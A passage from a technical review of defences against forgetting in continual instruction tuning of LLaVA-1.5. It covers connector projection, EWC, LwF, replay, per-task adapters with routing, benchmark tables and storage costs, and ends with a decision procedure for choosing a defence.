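The connector is a natural place to try projection because all tasks share it, it is small, and Gao and colleagues showed that it forgets. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation* applies null-space projection to the connector of LLaVA-1.5 as part of a method called DRAPE, which freezes the image encoder and the language model. Each task gets its own small network that produces ten prompt vectors from the picture and the question, and a router picks the network at test time. Of the shared parts that produce answers, only the connector changes from one task to the next.

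For each of the connector's two linear layers, DRAPE works as follows:

1. During a stage, record the vectors v that enter the layer.
2. At the end, average the products vvᵀ over all vectors from all stages so far. This needs one matrix per layer, however many tasks there are.
3. Decompose the matrix and keep the fewest leading directions that hold 99% of the total.
4. Build Π = V⊥V⊥ᵀ from the remaining directions V⊥, always leaving at least one.
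5. In the next stage, replace the layer's gradient G with GΠ.

A step along GΠ changes the layer's output for an old vector only through the part of that vector in V⊥. By construction, these parts hold at most 1% of the old vectors' total squared length, so on average the part in V⊥ can be up to a tenth of a vector's length. The old outputs are therefore only approximately preserved, and an optimiser such as AdamW could weaken this protection further because DRAPE projects the gradient, not the finished update.

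The ablation on CoIN removes the projection and leaves everything else in place:

| Version | Just-learned average | Final average | ImageNet at the end | VizWiz at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without projection | 69.01 | 64.86 | 83.62 | 49.83 |
| With projection | 68.05 | 67.48 | 94.16 | 54.43 |

Projection cost about 1 point of new learning and cut the average loss by the end of the sequence from 4.15 points to 0.57. The net gain was 2.62 points, half of which came from ImageNet alone. TextVQA gained 3.8 points and locating objects 2.5, while GQA, VQAv2 and OCR-VQA were slightly worse. (The paper prints backward transfer with the sign reversed, so its positive values mean forgetting.)

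The experiment omits an important comparison with a connector frozen after the first stage. Freezing would completely prevent forgetting in the connector and require no stored matrices. It might work almost as well as projection if the prompt networks do most of the new learning.

*Projector Subspace Optimization for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) provides evidence that the connector is worth training. Tuning only the connector's last layer on all six UCIT tasks jointly scored 78.00, which is 98.6% of the score from joint LoRA tuning of the language model. When the same layer was trained in a sequence of stages, with updates limited to directions chosen by the paper's method, the final score was 72.49. Training the connector's first layer instead gave 66.80.

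### How much image features overlap

Gradient projection leaves little room to learn when inputs from a new task lie in the same directions as inputs from old ones. This is likely for images, because the frozen encoder represents every photograph with the same set of features for edges, textures, objects and backgrounds. Instructions can differ more between tasks, since a request for a bounding box and a request for a caption share few words, but six of CoIN's eight tasks use the same instruction.

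*Projector Subspace Optimization* measured, for images, how much of a new task's gradient, after rescaling, fell within different sets of input directions over the first 300 training steps. The new tasks were VizWiz captions and IconQA. The directions selected by the paper's method captured 6 to 12 times as much of the gradient as those that old image features hardly used. Random directions captured about as little as the hardly used ones. Most of what the connector could learn from the new tasks therefore lay along directions that the old tasks already occupied. InfLoRA's ablation supports this conclusion, since a B built from the new pictures' main directions caused more forgetting than a random one.

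This may explain why projection interfered so little with DRAPE's learning of new tasks. When only a small part of the gradient lies in the allowed directions, projection nearly freezes the connector, and the prompt networks must learn the rest. Projection would interfere more with a method that relies on the connector to learn new tasks.

Tasks can overlap in this sense even when their images look different. DRAPE's router chose the right prompt network often enough to come within 0.7 points of a run that was given the task identity, so the tasks' average features are easy to tell apart. But projection depends on which directions the features span. For example, inputs near (1, 0.1) and inputs near (1, −0.1) are easy to separate, yet both lie almost entirely along the first axis, so a projection that protects one group blocks nearly all learning from the other.

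Neither paper compares images with text, but a team can do so on its own sequence of tasks before committing to projection. For each layer, it computes the share of a new input's squared length that lies in the stored directions, ‖Mᵀx‖² / ‖x‖², and averages it separately over image positions and word positions. For example, if the stored direction is (1, 1) and the new input is (1, 0.9), the share is 99.7%. If the share is that high for image positions but not for word positions, projection will mainly restrict what the model can learn from images.

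## Choosing a defence: retention, new learning, memory and computing cost

Most of the results so far come from papers that propose one defence and run the others for comparison. MCITlib offers a fairer basis for choosing because Guo and colleagues trained every method on the same 7-billion-weight LLaVA-1.5 model, kept no examples from earlier tasks, and gave the adapters comparable sizes. The library doesn't include EWC, LwF or null-space projection. Its closest method to EWC is RegLoRA, the penalty in *SEFE*, and its closest to projection is O-LoRA. Three of its methods, DISCO, HiDe-LLaVA and ModalPrompt, come from the research group that built it.

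### Points never learned and points forgotten

The final average is the average score right after learning each task, minus whatever the model lost afterwards. A method's gap to separate copies of the model, each tuned on one task, is therefore the sum of the points it never learned and the points it forgot. The separate copies average 76.19 on UCIT and 65.29 on the five domains.

| Method | UCIT, final average | Never learned | Forgotten | Domains, final average | Never learned | Forgotten |
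|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 61.24 | −0.70 | 15.65 | 53.00 | 0.31 | 11.98 |
| MoELoRA | 58.98 | 5.02 | 12.19 | 54.78 | 0.35 | 10.16 |
| HiDe-LLaVA | 62.29 | 6.23 | 7.67 | 55.31 | 4.52 | 5.46 |
| O-LoRA | 64.35 | 0.18 | 11.66 | 55.54 | 0.13 | 9.62 |
| *SEFE* | 66.54 | 0.21 | 9.44 | 58.51 | 0.28 | 6.50 |
| DISCO | 69.66 | 0.32 | 6.21 | 60.33 | 0.51 | 4.45 |
| ModalPrompt, 1 to 3 passes | 52.53 | 23.54 | 0.12 | 53.94 | 11.42 | −0.07 |
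| ModalPrompt, 10 passes | 60.71 | 15.43 | 0.05 | 61.78 | 3.45 | 0.06 |

ModalPrompt forgot almost nothing on UCIT, but it fell 23.54 points short when first learning the tasks. The score matrices in *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* show this on ImageNet-R, where ModalPrompt scored 51.10 right after that stage and 51.07 at the end. Plain LoRA forgot 34 points, falling from 92.00 to 58.03, but still finished ahead. On ArxivQA, ModalPrompt learned well, and its stability helped it finish ahead of plain LoRA, at 87.27 against 77.63.

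Longer training narrows ModalPrompt's shortfall. With ten passes per task, it gained 8 points on each sequence and became the best method on the five domains. Guo and colleagues overlook this run when they name DISCO the best on both sequences. The amount of training probably explains part of the disagreement with the original paper, *ModalPrompt* (2024), which reports gains of 9.60% and 14.26% over earlier LoRA-based and prompt-based methods.

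O-LoRA, SEFE and DISCO learned almost as much as the separate copies but differed in what they forgot. On UCIT they closed 21%, 35% and 56% of the gap between plain LoRA and the separate copies. O-LoRA's 3.11-point lead over plain LoRA comes entirely from ImageNet-R, the first task, where it finished 19.47 points ahead. Its average over the other five tasks was slightly lower than plain LoRA's. A team whose first task matters no more than the others should check the scores for each task before choosing O-LoRA for its average.

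These results come from single runs. In the paper on *CART*, a method that stores a connector and an adapter for each task, Zhang, Hu and Zhou (2026) repeated DISCO on UCIT with five random seeds and got final averages from 68.50 to 69.54. A one-point lead can therefore be due to chance, but the gaps between O-LoRA, *SEFE* and DISCO are larger than that.

A second common protocol gives nearly the same score for DISCO and a very different one for plain LoRA. Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, put nine methods and baselines into one code library and ran them on UCIT:

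| Method | MCITlib | *PRISM* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 61.24 | 37.90 |
| MoELoRA | 58.98 | 60.79 |
| HiDe-LLaVA | 62.29 | 60.08 |
| DISCO | 69.66 | 69.54 |
| ModalPrompt | 52.53 (1 pass), 60.71 (10 passes) | 67.93 (4 passes) |

DISCO beats plain LoRA by 8 points in MCITlib and by 32 in *PRISM*. The lead differs almost entirely because plain LoRA scores lower in *PRISM*. Both libraries trained plain LoRA for one pass at a learning rate of 2e-4, but MCITlib used rank 16 and *PRISM* used rank 96. This fits the suspicion, raised by the three driving scores, that a high-rank adapter shared by all tasks forgets more.

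*PRISM* also includes TriGap, a sequence of ten tasks ranging from medical images to flood photographs, on which the differences between methods are smaller. Plain LoRA ended at 37.21 and DISCO at 46.54, while HiDe-LLaVA did worse than plain LoRA, at 32.53. *PRISM* includes no comparison with separate copies of the model for each task or with joint training, so we can't tell from its table how much of the remaining loss a better defence could recover.

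### What each defence stores and computes

Storage and computing needs differ much more than the scores do.

| Defence | What the team keeps | Extra work per stage |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | One Fisher value per protected weight, and the old weights | Gradients on a sample of the task's data, once |
| RegLoRA | The positions of the largest changes | Sorting the entries of each weight change |
| LwF | A frozen copy of the previous model, during the stage only | One more forward pass per batch |
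| GPM and null-space methods | The main directions of old inputs in each layer | One pass over a sample, a decomposition, and a projection at each step |
| O-LoRA | Every earlier adapter | A penalty on overlap with each of them |
| Separate modules | One adapter per task, and statistics for recognising the task | Collecting those statistics, then choosing a module for every question |
| Replay | Old examples | A share of the training steps |

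At two bytes per number, the 7-billion-weight language model in LLaVA-1.5 takes 14 gigabytes. For a team using full tuning and about to start its eighth task, EWC needs a set of Fisher values and a set of old weights, 28 gigabytes in all. LwF needs one frozen copy of the model, 14 gigabytes. Keeping a separate model for each of the seven old tasks takes 98 gigabytes.

The memory needed for gradient projection depends on the width of each layer's inputs. The model has 32 layers, and each has four distinct sets of inputs to its large matrices, three of width 4,096 and one of width 11,008. Storing 500 directions for each set takes 500 × 23,296 × 32, or about 373 million numbers, which is 0.75 gigabytes at two bytes each. Storage never exceeds about 5.5 gigabytes, because once old tasks use more than half of the directions, the team can store the unused ones instead.

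The rows and columns of the seven large matrices in each layer add up to 78,080. A rank-16 LoRA adapter on all of them, across 32 layers, therefore has 16 × 78,080 × 32 numbers, or about 40 million, and takes 80 megabytes. EWC's memory use does not shrink in proportion, because a penalty on the product of the adapter's thin matrices still needs a Fisher value for each of the 6.5 billion entries in the full matrices.

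| Defence, at the eighth task | Full tuning | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 28 GB | 13 GB |
| RegLoRA, one bit per entry | | 0.8 GB |
| LwF | 14 GB | 0.08 GB |
| Projection, 500 directions per set of inputs | 0.75 GB | 0.75 GB |
| Separate modules for seven old tasks | 98 GB | 0.56 GB |
| Replay, 180 examples of 100 kilobytes | 0.02 GB | 0.02 GB |

The Fisher values that EWC stores for this LoRA model take up as much space as about 160 rank-16 adapters. That storage is fixed, so a team would need well over a hundred tasks before separate adapters took up more space. The usual objection to separate modules, that their storage grows with every task, does matter with full tuning.

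Computing time matters more than disk space for several methods. ModalPrompt takes about ten times as long to train with ten passes per task as with one. Chen, Xiao and Tang report 6 to 10 hours on an A100 graphics processor for each stage with LLaVA-1.5-7B. At that rate, trying five penalty strengths on three tasks takes 90 to 150 hours, longer than training on the full eight-task sequence once. Engineering time also matters, because many older continual-learning techniques, as Tang, Shi and colleagues note, don't work with gradient checkpointing or DeepSpeed, two standard tools for fitting large models into memory.

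### Three scores for EWC on the same benchmark

A team might hope to extend the MCITlib table with EWC scores from other papers. On CoIN, EWC has a final average of 36.74 in one paper, 32.90 in another and 48.95 in a third:

| | Chen and colleagues, *CoIN* | Chen, Xiao and Tang, July 2026 | Zhang and colleagues, *CART*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, final average | 36.74 | 32.90 | 48.95 |
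| Plain tuning in the same table | 30.57 | 28.74 | 29.06 |
| MoELoRA in the same table | 35.86 | 37.13 | 37.48 |
| Base model | LLaVA | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 |
| Training examples per task | 40% of each dataset, about 5,000 to 66,000 | Capped at the same maximum, unless the benchmark sets its own | 20,000 to about 34,600 |
| Parts trained | LoRA | LoRA | LoRA and connector |
| LoRA rank | 128 | 16 | 16 |
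| Test questions | 1,000 to 107,000 per task | Each dataset's official split | 3,000 per task |
| λ for EWC | 0.1 | Not listed | Not listed |

The base model alone could explain much of the spread in scores, since LLaVA-1.5 started with an advantage on several of CoIN's datasets. EWC's score is 12 points higher in *CART* than in *CoIN*, and two tasks account for 7 of those points. EWC ended at 34.96 in *CART* and 2.67 in *CoIN* on locating objects, and at 31.88 and 8.18 on ImageNet.

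The lead over plain tuning is no more consistent across papers than the score. It is 6 points in *CoIN*, 4 in the July paper and 20 in *CART*, partly because the plain-tuning results are borrowed. In the July paper, the plain LoRA and MoELoRA rows both match Chen and colleagues' full-data run, although the paper lists a newer base model and a smaller rank. In *CART*, every column of the plain row except ImageNet matches Chen and colleagues' experiment with a different instruction for each task. EWC also beats MoELoRA in two of the papers but scores lower in the third.

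On UCIT, whether EWC appears to help depends on which paper the plain-tuning score comes from. *CART* reports 50.19 for EWC and 61.24 for plain tuning, which would mean that EWC lowered the score by 11 points. But the 61.24 comes from MCITlib, while *CART* says its training setup follows *PRISM*, where plain LoRA scored 37.90. Against that score, EWC would look 12 points better than no defence. *CART*'s table also takes its O-LoRA, MoELoRA and HiDe-LLaVA results from MCITlib, and its DISCO row matches *PRISM*'s.

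The July paper also gives a combined result for MCITlib's sequences that includes EWC and LwF. Plain LoRA ended at 50.22, EWC at 49.51, LwF at 49.10, O-LoRA at 52.35 and SEFE at 54.26. On the paper's own sequence of documents, charts and photographs, however, EWC and LwF beat plain LoRA by about 3.5 and 2.4 points. Neither result suggests that a standard EWC or LwF penalty is enough to fix severe forgetting, but the paper lists no λ for EWC, so a poorly chosen penalty strength could explain EWC's weak results.

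### Setting the strength when the old data is gone

EWC needs a penalty strength λ, LwF needs a weight on its distillation term, and GPM needs a threshold for how much of the old inputs to protect. Researchers can find the best value by training on the whole sequence several times and comparing final averages. A team partway through a real sequence can't do this because it doesn't have the later tasks, and if it had to delete the old data, it has no old validation questions either.

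A method that tunes its strength on stored validation examples from old tasks is using old data, so a fair comparison would be replay of the same examples. *PRISM* stored 180 examples, 36 for each old UCIT task, and replaying them raised plain LoRA's score from 37.90 to 61.18. A score of 61.18 is no better than MCITlib's plain run, so the gain partly reflects a weak baseline. A validation set of 100 questions for each of the five old tasks would hold almost three times as many examples as *PRISM* stored.

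Chen, Xiao and Tang call this a "hidden replay signal". They chose their own method's strengths on the validation split of their first sequence only, and kept them for every later stage and benchmark. How well this works depends on how well the strengths carry over to other sequences. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) also used one group of settings on both UCIT and TriGap for *CRAM*, a method that shares adapters between similar tasks. When they varied three of those settings on UCIT, the published value was the best in each case, and the neighbouring values scored 1.0 to 4.5 points lower. Four of the six neighbours would have put CRAM behind SAME, the strongest competing method. A team that could not score the old tasks could not have known which value was best.

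Some of the choice can rest on data the team still has:

- **A practice sequence.** Before the first real stage, the team assembles public datasets with the same answer formats and similar pictures, tunes the strength on those, and then leaves it alone.
- **A limit on lost learning.** The team trains the new task with several strengths and keeps the largest one that stays within, say, two points of the undefended run on that task. This needs only current data, but it doesn't reveal how much protection the limit buys. In the two-weight example, allowing an error of 0.1 on task B gives λ = 0.11 with diagonal EWC, and A's output still falls from 2 to 1.1.
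- **The penalty as a forecast.** If the Fisher values are on the right scale, ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)² estimates how much the old tasks' loss has risen. At (0.5, 1) in the example it gives 0.125, which is exactly the loss on A. It can be too low when weights move together, so a large value is a warning and a small one is weak reassurance.

The threshold for projection is easier to postpone. If the team keeps the summed products of old inputs described for FPCD, it can decompose them again when the next task arrives, measure how much of the new gradient remains after projection at thresholds of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and then choose. For the model above, those sums take about 22 gigabytes at four bytes per number, far more than the directions themselves.

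### Separate modules and the problem of guessing the task

DISCO led MCITlib's UCIT table by keeping an adapter for each task, and methods of this kind also rank highest in *PRISM*, *CART* and *CRAM*. They are the main alternative to penalties and projection, because later training can't overwrite a frozen adapter. DISCO still lost 6.21 points on UCIT after learning its tasks.

Such losses can come from any part that the tasks still share. Zhang and colleagues gave each UCIT task its own adapter and told the model which one to use, but kept training the connector. Scores on the early tasks still fell, and several ended lower than in a run with the connector frozen from the start, even though training the connector had improved the scores right after each stage. When they retrained the adapters against the final connector, much of the loss came back, which suggests a mismatch between old adapters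 and new image features. A team that uses separate adapters should therefore freeze the connector or store a copy of it with each adapter.

The other source is the choice of module. Questions reach a deployed model without a label showing whether they belong to the receipts task or the charts task. DISCO compares the input's CLIP features with a stored average for each task and weights the adapters by similarity. CART stores each task's average features and a shared measure of their spread, and uses them to calculate how probable the input is under each task. It does this separately for the connectors and the adapters, then adjusts both sets of weights so that a connector and an adapter trained together tend to be chosen together.

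Suppose the picture fits two tasks equally well, so their connectors each have a weight of 0.5, but the picture and question together give the tasks' adapters weights of 0.8 and 0.2. *CART* multiplies each connector's weight by e raised to twice the weight of the same task's adapter, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The connectors' weights become 0.77 and 0.23. The same step for the adapters then gives 0.92 and 0.08, and further rounds move both sets of weights further towards the first task.

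With the same general design, the way of choosing modules changed the final average on UCIT a great deal:

| Way of choosing in *CART* | Final average |
|---|---|
| The most probable connector and the most probable adapter, chosen separately | 68.29 |
| Weighted mixtures, chosen separately | 69.87 |
| One shared set of weights for both | 71.80 |
| Mixtures adjusted to agree | 75.67 |

The last score is 0.5 points from the 76.19 that separate copies reached in MCITlib, where the tester knew the task. The two scores come from different training runs, so the gap does not measure the routing error.

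Guessing which task a question belongs to is probably easier on these benchmarks than in use, because most datasets have their own fixed wording. Tang, Xie and colleagues reworded each UCIT instruction four ways, and their method still placed 99.98% of the questions in the right group, with an average change in accuracy of −0.23 points. But the reworded prompts still included the required answer format. A user who photographs a receipt and asks "how much was it?" gives the router fewer clues. Questions that belong to no task are harder still, because a router that always picks an adapter will send them to one trained for another purpose. A team can set a threshold so that a question that matches no task closely enough goes to the base model with no adapter, which is the simplest way to protect general ability.

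Growth is the smaller problem for LoRA-sized modules, but published comparisons tend to hide it. MCITlib and *PRISM* fix a total rank and divide it among the tasks, so each of UCIT's six tasks gets rank 16 from a total of 96, and each of TriGap's ten tasks gets rank 8 from a total of 80. This division requires knowing the number of tasks before the first stage. Tang, Shi and colleagues observed that the number of parameters per task affected accuracy considerably on TriGap.

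Two methods limit the growth. *CART* sets a maximum number of connector-adapter pairs and merges the two whose tasks have the most similar inputs. On the six UCIT tasks, it scored 75.67 with a maximum of five pairs and 70.9 with a maximum of four. Merging random pairs at that limit scored 6.2 points lower.

*CRAM* lets tasks reuse each other's adapters only when their instructions ask for the same answer format. This is based on a test in which Tang, Xie and colleagues rewrote ArxivQA questions to call for a letter, the text of an option, a short answer, or yes or no. Training on one format badly hurt performance on the others, though the replies were often right in content. By contrast, training on VizWiz captions raised the score on Flickr30k captions above the base model's. At the start of each stage, *CRAM* trains a temporary adapter for 5% of the steps and gives the new task only the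 directions that older adapters in its group don't cover. On UCIT, the average rank was about 8 and the final average was 74.73. On TriGap, the final average was 47.79, only 1.25 points above DISCO.

### A decision procedure

The answers to these questions narrow the choice, in this order.

1. **Does plain tuning already work?** Train merged LoRA on the first two or three tasks, together with a separate copy for each. If the merged model ends within a point or two of the copies, a defence has almost nothing to recover, and the team should spend its effort on testing later stages.

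2. **May any old examples stay?** If so, replay them before trying anything else, with a share for every task and answer format. Storing 1% of each dataset worked well for He and colleagues. A tiny memory may not be enough for a long sequence, since 20 examples per old task added only 1.87 points on TriGap.

3. **Will the software know the task?** If receipts arrive through one form and charts through another, use a separate adapter for each and freeze the connector. This removes the need to guess, and with LoRA the storage stays small for dozens of tasks.

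4. **If the task is unknown, how different are the tasks?** When the pictures or the instructions differ clearly, use separate adapters with a router, and test the router on reworded questions and on questions from outside the sequence. When the tasks share an answer format and similar photographs, a router has less to separate, so one set of weights is more sensible. Start with merged LoRA at a low learning rate and add a penalty on the product of the thin matrices. LwF suits similar tasks best, though even there its gain was small. Use projection only if new inputs have a large share outside the stored directions.

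5. **How many stages will there be?** For a handful, any of these is affordable. For dozens, prefer storage that doesn't grow, such as a running total of Fisher values, or a capped set of adapters that merges similar tasks. Track the just-learned average at every stage, because both heavy penalties and projection can gradually stop the model from learning.

6. **Which loss would do more harm, on the tuned tasks or in general use?** If the tuned tasks matter most, choose by the final average and the worst single task. If general use matters most, keep the adapters separate from the original weights so that unfamiliar questions can go to the base model, and mix public instruction data into each stage. A team that must have a single set of weights should collect Fisher values or input directions from the base model before the first stage. In either case, an open-ended test should have a veto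 over the choice.
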